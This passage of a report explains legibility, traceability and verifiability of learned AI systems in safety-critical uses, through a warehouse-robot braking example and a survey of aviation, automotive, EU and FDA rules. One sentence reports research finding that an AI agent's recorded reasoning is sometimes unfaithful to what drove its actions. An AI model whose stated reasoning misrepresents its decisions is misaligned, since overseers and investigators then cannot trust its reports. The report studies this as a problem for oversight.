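# Legibility, traceability and verifiability of AI decisions in safety-critical systems

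## What do legibility, traceability and verifiability mean?

A system is legible if a person can read its algorithm and tell what it will do. It is traceable if a person can follow any single decision from input to output. It is verifiable if a computer can prove that the system obeys a stated rule in every situation that its designers permit. These properties matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* gives aircraft autopilots and train brakes as everyday examples, alongside driverless cars, in which algorithms decide when to turn and brake.

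For decades, people wrote the software in safety-critical systems line by line. Safety engineers could analyse the hazards, specify what the software had to do and check the code against that specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this process, and international standards set it out for cars, railways and aircraft. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training or search, so there may be no line of code to check in this way.

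### Written software and learned software

Neural networks are the usual example. Each layer of a network takes in numbers, such as sensor readings, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the ones the developers want, so nobody sets the weights by hand or has to know what any one of them is for. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes an engineer's 1999 complaint that inspecting these values reveals little about why a network produced a certain result.

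Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that in the early decades of AI, programs manipulated symbols with fixed meanings, and a user could often follow the chain of reasoning. Networks with millions of learned parameters perform better than those programs on tasks such as recognising objects in images, but their size is one reason people cannot interpret their outputs. Engineers therefore tend to treat a network as a black box, meaning that they know only its inputs and outputs.

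Some learned systems, such as decision trees, are much plainer. A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, like a flow chart. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, pointed out that such a tree is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, so an algorithm that learns a tree from examples has produced a program. *Transparent AI by Design* (Demirović, 2025) describes a small tree as one that typically needs only three or four questions to settle a case. Trees can control machines as well as classify data. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) gives interpretability as the attraction of using them as control policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation.

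### A robot that brakes

Take a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. Ten times a second its controller receives the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, the robot's speed and the weight of its load, and it decides whether to brake or keep driving. Suppose that a learning algorithm has produced this tree:

- Obstacle at 2.5 metres or more: keep driving.
- Obstacle nearer than 2.5 metres, speed 1 metre per second or less: brake if the obstacle is nearer than 0.8 metres, otherwise keep driving.
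- Obstacle nearer than 2.5 metres, speed above 1 metre per second, load over 200 kilograms: brake.
- Obstacle nearer than 2.5 metres, speed above 1 metre per second, load of 200 kilograms or less: brake if the obstacle is nearer than 1.3 metres, otherwise keep driving.

Suppose also that a second team has trained a neural network for the same job, with the same three inputs and two inner layers of 64 units each. The network has about 4,500 weights, making it tiny by current standards.

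**Legibility** is the degree to which a person can read the system's algorithm and correctly predict what the system will do. An engineer with the tree on a sheet of paper can predict what the robot will do without switching it on. For example, the robot brakes if it is 2 metres from an obstacle, moving at 1.5 metres per second and carrying 300 kilograms. If it is carrying 150 kilograms instead, it drives on until the gap falls below 1.3 metres. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) likewise calls a model intelligible to the extent that a user can predict how a change in an input will change the output. The engineer can also see that the tree doesn't distinguish people from pallets, and she may want a wider margin for people. She could learn none of this from a printout of the network's 4,500 weights without doing the arithmetic, which amounts to running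 the program by hand.

**Traceability** is the degree to which a person can follow a single decision from input to output through meaningful steps. Suppose the robot hits a rack. The log shows that shortly before the impact, the distance was 1.6 metres, the speed was 1.8 metres per second and the load was 180 kilograms. An investigator can follow the branch the controller took: the rack was nearer than 2.5 metres but not yet within 1.3 metres, the speed was above 1 metre per second and the load was under the limit, so the robot kept driving. She then weighs the load and finds that it is 320 kilograms. The scale reading in the log was wrong, so the controller took the branch for light loads and the robot started to brake too late. The trace is the record of steps she used, and each step refers to something in the warehouse that she can measure.

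The network can also leave a record if its developers log every operation. The log of one decision would contain more than 4,000 multiplications. It would be complete and exact but would hardly help the investigator, because no single multiplication corresponds to the load or the gap. She lacks a record at the right level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the degree of detail at which one describes a process, from single arithmetic operations up to goals and reasons.

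**Verifiability** is the degree to which a computer can prove that the system meets a specification on every permitted input. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For example, the robot's specification might require it to brake whenever the obstacle is nearer than the robot's stopping distance. At speed *v*, the robot travels 0.1*v* metres before the next reading and then *v*²/(2*a*) metres while braking. In this example, its deceleration *a* is 1 metre per second squared with a load over 200 kilograms and 2 with a lighter one.

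Testing means trying examples. If the sensors measure distance up to 10 metres in steps of a centimetre, speed up to 2 metres per second in steps of a centimetre per second, and mass up to 500 kilograms in steps of a kilogram, there are a hundred million combinations of readings. A computer could run this small tree on all of them. But if a camera that delivers 100 by 100 grey pixels in 256 shades replaces the distance sensor, the number of possible inputs has about 24,000 digits, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

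Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, checks whole regions of inputs at once. The robot can break the rule only where the tree's output is "keep driving", which happens on three branches. Stopping distance grows with speed and load, so checking the fastest and heaviest case on each of these branches is enough.

| Branch that ends in "keep driving" | Worst case on the branch | Distance needed | Obstacle is at least |
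|---|---|---|---|
| Distant obstacle | 2 m/s, heavy load | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 m | 2.5 m away |
| Slow robot | 1 m/s, heavy load | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 m | 0.8 m away |
| Fast robot, light load | 2 m/s, light load | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m | 1.3 m away |

Three comparisons are enough to answer the question for every possible reading. One can use a computer to try to answer the same question about the network, but it must account for all the ways 128 inner units can combine, and the work can grow very quickly with the network's size.

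The robot that hit the rack had a formally verified controller. But the proof was about the controller's readings, and its reading of the load was wrong. The proof also assumed that obstacles stand still, while people move. MIRI quotes the AI researcher John Fox, who warned in 1993 that such a guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. Weld and Bansal raise the same concern about programs that plan by search. The descriptions of actions built into these programs are usually approximations, and a proof can't be trusted if its premises may be wrong. Formal verification has still been useful in practice. MIRI's list of successes by 2013 includes flight control, rail control, pacemakers and operating system kernels, though engineers had usually verified only the critical parts.

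Different people need these properties at different times. Winfield (2017), in *The infrastructure of life 2*, writes that a certifier must be able to examine a system's processes against safety standards, while an accident investigator must be able to trace the internal process that led to the accident. Needs also differ between projects. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, writes that a project may need explanations after the event if the law requires an account of accidents, but may put more weight on predicting behaviour beforehand if no accident is tolerable.

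Some authors draw the boundaries between these terms differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines legibility for AI agents (programs that plan and act through software tools) as the ability to represent their planning, tool choices and intermediate steps in terms that people can understand. That definition covers much of what this report calls traceability. The document reserves "auditability" for whether anyone can reconstruct what the agent did, so an exact log of multiplications would be enough to make an agent auditable.

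### Tracing a decision and tracing a requirement

Safety engineers used the word "traceability" before anyone applied it to learned systems. Requirements traceability is the ability to follow a requirement from the person who asked for it, through the design and the code, to the test that confirms it, and back again. An engineer on the robot project would keep a table that links the sentence "the robot shall stop before any stationary obstacle" to the lines of code that set the braking distances, and those lines to their tests. Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment require such links.

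Such a table describes the development of the product, and an engineer can complete it before the robot ever moves. Decision traceability concerns a single event in operation, involving a particular robot, rack and set of readings. A project can have one kind of traceability without the other. The team with the network can link the stopping requirement to the training data, the file of weights and a thousand passed tests, and still be unable to explain why the robot kept driving on the day of the collision. The tree makes both kinds easier, because an engineer can link a requirement to the 1.3-metre threshold and an investigator can find that threshold as a step in a trace.

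A record of broken rules cannot replace a trace either. Some robots carry a runtime guard, a small component that checks a larger one during operation and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) observes that such methods detect when a system violates its constraints but do not show how it reached its decisions.

### Readable models and added explanations

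Developers can build the system as a readable model from the start, as with the tree, or they can keep the black box and attach an explanation afterwards. In the warehouse, the team with the network might train a second, small tree to imitate it and give that tree to the safety inspector. Ward uses "explanation" for both the model itself, if people understand it easily, and an approximation of the model.

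This difference matters greatly for safety. Weld and Bansal note that an added explanation inherently differs from how the system operates, so a user cannot be sure that it conceals nothing important. If the imitation tree agrees with the network in 99 decisions out of 100, the collision may well be the one where they disagree, and an inspector who studies the tree will conclude that the robot should have braked. An explanation is faithful if it matches the causes of the decision, and this must be established separately from how convincing it sounds.

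Demirović goes further and argues that no method can reliably explain an opaque model, because if one could, developers would discard the model and run the explanation instead. This is a good argument against explanations meant to hold for all inputs, but a weaker one against explanations of a single decision. Such an explanation might correctly account for one collision without being able to control a robot. Demirović's argument also does not address Weld and Bansal's point that developers can add explanations to whatever technique performs best at the time, whereas readable models may perform worse on some tasks. Demirović accepts that decision trees suit well-structured tabular data better than images.

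### Where the demands come from

People began to demand legibility, traceability and verifiability at different times and for different reasons. In 1977 Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI, compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms and buckets but not enough to stop them. She asked how to write programs that would keep humans in control. Part of her answer, which MIRI reprints, was that programs should be "intelligible and explicit", so that their workings are not buried in the code. She was asking for legibility from programmers who could still choose how to write their programs.

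In the same year, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed a program that played the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) recounts that Thompson lacked a complete set of rules, so he had the machine work out the right move in each of four million positions and store the moves in a look-up table. Anyone could look up a position, but four million entries do not teach a player how to win the endgame, and Michie wanted learning programs to reduce such tables to compact rules. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2* (Michie, 1982) had already named intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed.

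Traceability entered the discussion through expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice from a store of if-then rules. In his 1985 survey, Michie reserved the name for systems that could justify their decisions on demand, which they could do simply by displaying the sequence of rules that led to the advice. He also had evidence that learned rules could be worth reading. Researchers in Illinois trained a program on 307 cases of soybean disease and tested its rules on 376 new ones. The rules diagnosed more than 99% of the new cases correctly, compared with 83% for rules supplied by the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93%, then adopted the program's rules as his reference material.

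In 1988, Michie turned the aim into three criteria. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that it must teach the result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone. Most later work settled for the weak criterion because accuracy was easier to measure than comprehension. When Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues published *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* in 2018, they knew of no earlier attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion. Their measure for it was how accurately people can apply a learned program to new cases after studying the program briefly.

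Writing in 2009 about machine learning in safety-related applications, Nusser said that specialists distrust neural networks, even when they are very accurate on the available data, because it is not feasible to prove that they will perform well on all possible inputs. Nusser added that a wrong decision in such fields is often impossible to correct. Nusser also wanted solutions that experts in the field could validate, which links legibility to verifiability, but conceded that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to interpret.

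MIRI's 2013 summary centered on Nusser's argument, but it also questioned the usual ranking of methods, in which logic and trees count as transparent and networks as opaque. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, this may no longer be true, since a user can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a given statement. MIRI also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

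More recent proposals combine some of these demands. Demirović asks for outputs that are "intrinsically understandable and verifiable", and relies on the structure of the tree to make single decisions traceable. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a research agenda from an AI safety company, calls for AI built from understandable parts. Developers would keep black boxes to a minimum, record where each one is, and be able to set bounds on what the whole system can do. The agenda does not require a computer to prove those bounds.

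## Which of the three do safety rules require?

Most rules for learned systems adapt a process that authorities already used for written software. Aviation has the strictest version of it.

### How aviation approves written software

Aircraft makers seeking regulatory approval for flight software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011, though they may propose another method. DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (a catastrophic accident) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The company must produce more evidence for levels closer to A.

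Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that, at level A, engineers must link four layers in both directions: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it without further information. Engineers also link the requirements to tests.

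Suppose the warehouse robot's makers had written its braking rules by hand and followed this process. They would start with the requirement to stop before any stationary obstacle, then write a high-level requirement about stopping distance and a low-level requirement that a fast robot with a light load shall brake when the obstacle is nearer than 1.3 metres. One line of code would implement the low-level requirement, and an assessor could trace that line back through the requirements to find out why it exists.

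Suppose a programmer added a line that keeps the robot driving whenever the load reads zero, so that she could run it on a test stand, and then forgot about it. Under DO-178C, her colleagues have two chances to catch the line. First, when they trace the code to the requirements, they find none that calls for it. Second, they must derive their tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code those tests execute. No requirement mentions a zero load, so the tests probably never reach the line and the tool reports a gap. DO-178C calls such a line extraneous code, and Zietsman notes that it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

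The tests must cover the code more thoroughly when a failure would be more dangerous. At level C, they must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

DO-178C requires traceability of requirements. It also requires some legibility, because reviewers have to read the code and compare it with the requirements. It does not require proof, though a supplement, DO-333, lets a company use formal proofs in place of some tests. DO-178C also does not require the software to explain individual decisions in flight, but an investigator can usually work those out afterwards from readable code and a recording of the inputs.

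### Where a trained network breaks the chain

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, lists three assumptions behind this process: engineers work from written knowledge, people design the software for other people to understand, and the source code traces back to what the function needs. A trained network's design is too complex for people to understand directly, and a machine has produced the lowest level of that design without reference to any individual requirement.

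The robot's team can link the stopping requirement to the training data, and the file of weights to the running code, but it can't link the training data to the weights. That would take low-level requirements, and the only candidates are sentences like "weight 3,017 shall be 0.42". Such a sentence is precise and testable, but nobody can say which part of the stopping requirement it serves.

The search for extraneous code fails too. A network's program is a short loop that multiplies and adds, so a single test can execute every line and achieve full coverage. If the network has learned to keep driving when the load reads zero, that behavior is spread over the weights, and no coverage report will show it.

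Zietsman attributes the break in the traceability chain partly to randomness, since a language model that samples its words can answer the same question differently each time. The networks that aviation is considering first do not have this problem, because engineers freeze their weights before delivery, so the same inputs give the same output. The chain still breaks, because a network can behave repeatably in ways that no requirement describes.

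Better tools for inspecting weights would not remove an earlier difficulty, which is specifying what the system should do. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French aerospace, rail and car companies, lists "specifiability" as a challenge separate from explainability and verifiability. Companies turn to machine learning for tasks that are hard to program, such as finding objects in images, and these are often hard to specify too. A requirement can say that the system shall recognise runways, but it can't be broken down much further, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway.

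### What aviation is putting in its place

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance for companies that want approval for learned systems. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026 the agency proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and advanced automation, which includes operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The concept paper sets out the evidence the agency expects from applicants, but it is not law.

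Most of that evidence concerns training and testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a W-shaped development process, which extends the older V-shaped one with phases for training and checking a model. Applicants must quantify how well the model will perform on new data, verify it against its requirements and show that it stays stable across its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

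The last demand comes close to verifiability. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the guidance asks for evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the domain, and it suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. The robot has three inputs, so dividing each into 20 intervals gives 8,000 boxes, which is manageable. Ten inputs would give about 10 trillion. Even with every box filled, this is testing rather than proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet the objectives and that this is a reason to develop formal verification, which researchers have already applied to small collision-avoidance networks. But when EASA (2026) summarised its demands in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it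 listed requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing and monitoring, and did not mention mathematical proof.

To meet the agency's legibility requirement, a company must give users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, with the level of detail depending on the situation. A pilot may need a short reason within seconds, while an investigator has months. Neither has a right to an algorithm that a person can read, so a company could meet the requirement by adding good explanations to a black box.

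EASA is preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as aviation's response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them and was planning a second proposal for particular fields of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

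Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

Where code can no longer be traced to requirements, the draft substitutes other kinds of traceability. Zietsman describes a move from tracing code to tracing the history of the data and the model, and from fixed behaviour to statistical limits on performance. An assessor could then learn which images went into training and which version of the model is on the aircraft, but not why the model made a particular decision.

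The draft limits what a company may do on this weaker evidence. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before delivery, and only up to level C. If the hazard analysis assigns a learned component to level A or B, the company cannot use the standard. Adding a conventional runtime guard may allow a lower level for a network inside a dangerous function, but the guard must then meet the higher level. In effect, the committee has accepted that it cannot yet replace the old chain for the functions whose failure is most likely to kill people.

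### Cars

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a document of this kind for carmakers, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is provisional, and ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a car's electronics, and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the system isn't good enough for the situation.

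A developer who follows the specification derives safety requirements for the learned component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, selects data and tests to match them, and uses the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Requirements can be traced as far as the model but not inside it, where the argument has to rest on evidence about data and performance. The specification does not require developers to use a readable model or to prove anything about an unreadable one. ISO 26262 goes only slightly further on proof, recommending formal verification of software at its two highest integrity levels.

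No law makes ISO/PAS 8800 compulsory, but a carmaker that ignored it might have trouble persuading a court or an approval authority that its methods were up to date.

### The EU AI Act

Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the developer decides which events are relevant. A log entry such as "obstacle detected, no braking" might satisfy Article 12, though it would not have helped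 the investigator find the faulty scale.

Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. This requires legibility, but a developer could meet much of the requirement with a good manual.

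The EU AI Act does not require developers to prove that a system meets a specification. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has set in advance, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Both allow for systems that are sometimes wrong. A developer can comply with the Act without ever writing a specification that allows no exceptions, such as "always brake within the stopping distance."

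Article 86 comes closest to requiring decision traceability. It gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions about them, including the role the AI system played. The right covers only uses on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on the list. Someone injured by the warehouse robot therefore could not use this article to get an explanation.

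The Act's use of "traceability" goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined traceability as the ability to keep track of a system's data, development and deployment, typically through documented records. This definition mostly covers the system's history, but the group also asked developers to document the system's decisions so that people could find out why one was wrong. Article 12 of the Act also requires records, but it does not require them to show why a decision was wrong.

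None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, the regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, a year later than originally planned.

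Even then, these articles will not apply directly to many safety-critical systems. For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves the details to the laws of each sector, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. The Omnibus also lets makers of machinery comply with machinery safety rules alone, so the warehouse robot now falls outside the articles on logging and transparency. The machinery rules may be more useful to an investigator, because the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires machines with "self-evolving" control systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. It is less clear whether a controller that stopped learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

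### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works mainly through guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. A draft from January 2025 advises makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model, its data and its performance in different patient groups, and to tell users in plain language what the AI does. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer may file a plan that states which changes it intends to make to a model after approval, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one. The plan provides a form of traceability by linking each new version of the model to a test the manufacturer agreed to beforehand.

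The strongest American demand for understandable decisions is a condition for exemption from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device. To qualify, it must let doctors independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software, and it must not analyse medical images. A program that can show its reasons may therefore avoid FDA review, whereas an opaque program that reads scans must undergo review and can pass on the basis of its test results. The law accepts traceability in place of evidence of performance, but doesn't require it for the devices whose answers doctors are least able to check.

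### Agents and the people who approve them

AI agents can take hundreds of steps in one task, using tools the model's developer may never have seen. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Two of these principles are auditability (whether people can reconstruct what an agent did) and legibility (whether they can understand it).

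Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders 400 vials of a drug instead of 40. Auditability requires logs that nobody can secretly alter and that show the agent opened the stock file, called the ordering tool with the number 400 and received a confirmation. An interface designed for legibility might also show that the agent mistook a monthly figure for a weekly one.

Legibility and auditability overlap. The logs that the companion report recommends for auditability already include the agent's reasoning, the plans it rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. For legibility, developers should also combine plans, tool use and compliance checks into a coherent account of each stage, and the organisations that run the agent should decide which decisions are serious enough to bring to a user's attention as they happen. Both depend on the recorded reasoning being faithful, and the companion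 report cites research showing that it sometimes is not. The principles have no legal force, and they describe testing and monitoring rather than proof.

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern an agent, which remain fixed. Every statement would need a link to a way to check it, and the document would need a stated expiry. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold, although the threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework. Even a perfect document would specify only what the agent is supposed to do.

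In a proposal titled *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) ask whether the people who approve a system understand it. Developers of dangerous technology often have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now that teams work under time pressure and AI can draft the documents, a case may read well even if nobody has understood the system.

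They would require two further documents. An Understanding Basis sets out why the safety argument holds together, what evidence supports it, how it fits with outside knowledge and which of its simplifications are true enough for the decision. For example, the proof about the warehouse robot assumes that obstacles stand still, and someone would have to defend that simplification for a building full of people. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. She has to show that she can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the decision, its framing, the system in its setting and the safety argument. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters.

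Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They found they could apply it, and looking for weak points in their understanding led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They designed tests for the decision-maker but did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass will make better decisions. A regulator that adopted the idea would require the safety argument to be legible. The model itself could remain a black box, provided the decision-maker could explain the consequences of that.

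### No instrument requires all three

None of the rules require proof. DO-178C comes closest to requiring strong forms of the other two properties, legibility and traceability, but it does so for code written by people. Among the rules for learned systems, the AI Act requires weaker versions of both, while the principles for agents include fuller versions but cannot be enforced.

| Instrument | Legibility | Traceability | Verifiability | Force in December 2026 |
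|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Reviewers must be able to read the code | Requirements to code and tests | Tests; proof optional | Accepted route to approval |
| EASA guidance and NPA 2025-07 | Explanations to suit the user and situation | Requirements, data and model | Evidence across operating conditions; no duty to prove | Guidance, plus a proposal |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | No readable model required | Data and model history | Performance thresholds | Draft, up to level C |
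| ISO/PAS 8800 | No readable model required | Safety requirements down to the model | Tests and a safety argument | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Users can interpret outputs | Event logs; explanations for some stand-alone uses | Tests against thresholds | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No readable model required | Data on safety-related decisions, for self-evolving systems | No duty to prove | Law, adopted in 2023 |
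| FDA guidance | Plain description for users | Planned changes to tests | Tests | Recommendations |
| US Cures Act exemption | Doctor can review the basis of advice | Reasons for each recommendation | None | Law, as a condition of exemption |
| Singapore Consensus principles | Understandable account of each stage | Tamper-evident logs | Tests and monitoring | None |
| Barrett and colleagues | Decision-maker understands the safety argument | Claims to evidence | No duty to prove | Research proposal |

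## When can people read a learned algorithm?

A regulator that required readable models would need a way to test whether people can read them. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues measured people's accuracy on new cases after a brief look at a program, a method modelled on school comprehension tests.

By this measure, a program's readability depends on who is reading it. A page of code may score well with programmers and badly with nurses. The test also makes people work from memory, which is harder than most safety reviews, where engineers can consult the program. The human study in *ReShap* (2026), a paper on readable control policies, uses an easier version in which participants see the policy alongside scenes from Atari video games and work out which action the agent would take. They rate their trust in the agent in a separate task, which is sensible because people may well trust a policy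 they can't predict.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three meanings of "transparency". Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation for a given input in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Developers can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem.

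The warehouse robot's tree is easy to simulate, and it is decomposable because every test uses a distance, a speed or a load. Algorithmic transparency adds little for someone who has to read the result, because a training method that mathematicians fully understand can still produce an enormous tree. It matters more if the team plans to retrain the robot on new data. Some later authors use "algorithmic transparency" differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Under that definition, the warehouse network would arguably be algorithmically transparent once its team published the weights.

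A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Weld and Bansal give the example of a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. The sum is impractical to do by hand, but anyone can look up one word and see what would happen if the writer left it out. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. If someone relabelled the robot's inputs x1, x2 and x3, an engineer could still calculate every output, but she wouldn't know what the inputs measured and so couldn't notice that the tree treats people and pallets alike. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested the two properties separately, by having people work out a formula's output in some questions and its behaviour as one variable changed in others.

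Even well-labelled parts can mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who looks only at the vaccination weight could read the model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

### Counting rules instead of testing readers

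Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on simple counts instead. For a decision tree, they count the tests, the leaves (the end points where the tree gives its answer) or the depth (the largest number of tests on any path). *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule, so the number of leaves is also the number of rules.

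Each test splits a path in two, so a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves and 2^*d* − 1 tests. The robot's tree has a depth of 4, 5 tests and 6 leaves. The table gives the size of the largest possible tree at three depths and how long a person would take to read it at ten seconds per test.

| Depth | Leaves | Tests in the whole tree | Tests in one decision | Time to read the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
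| 4 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 6 | 10.5 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 364 eight-hour days |

At the same speed, an investigator could follow one decision through the tree of depth 20 in under four minutes. But to find out whether the robot ever keeps driving when an obstacle is half a metre away, a reviewer would have to check every branch that such a reading could reach. There might be hundreds of thousands of these, so she would do better to use a computer. The deep tree is still traceable but no longer legible. Lipton allows for this by dividing simulatability into two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output. He adds that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

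A tree can also be easier to read than its depth suggests. If each test in a tree of depth 20 either gives the decision or leads to the next test, the tree has only 21 leaves and can be read like a checklist.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits its trees to a depth of six to keep them interpretable, following earlier work on compact trees. Each node in these trees uses a curve instead of an ordinary tree's single threshold, so one node can replace several. *Literati* (2026), which builds trees of the same type, treats the smaller number of nodes as the most direct help to a reader. That may be right, but each node takes longer to read, and the node count doesn't show whether the reader saves time overall. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses no human readers and scores policies by how much time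 and memory a computer needs to run them. This makes it easy to compare many policies, but the scores miss difficulties that only people have, such as working out what a variable called x17 means.

Program length is also an unreliable guide to whether people can read an algorithm. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They warn that these measures may rank explanations differently. For example, the four million entries in Thompson's chess table make a very long description, but a fairly short program can generate them from the rules of chess. Reading that program would not teach anyone the endgame either. A program can also be longer than its algorithm requires. MIRI quotes a 1998 observation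 that programs produced by simulated evolution often contain many irrelevant parts, which sometimes makes it almost impossible to find the core that performs the task.

### People who read learned rules

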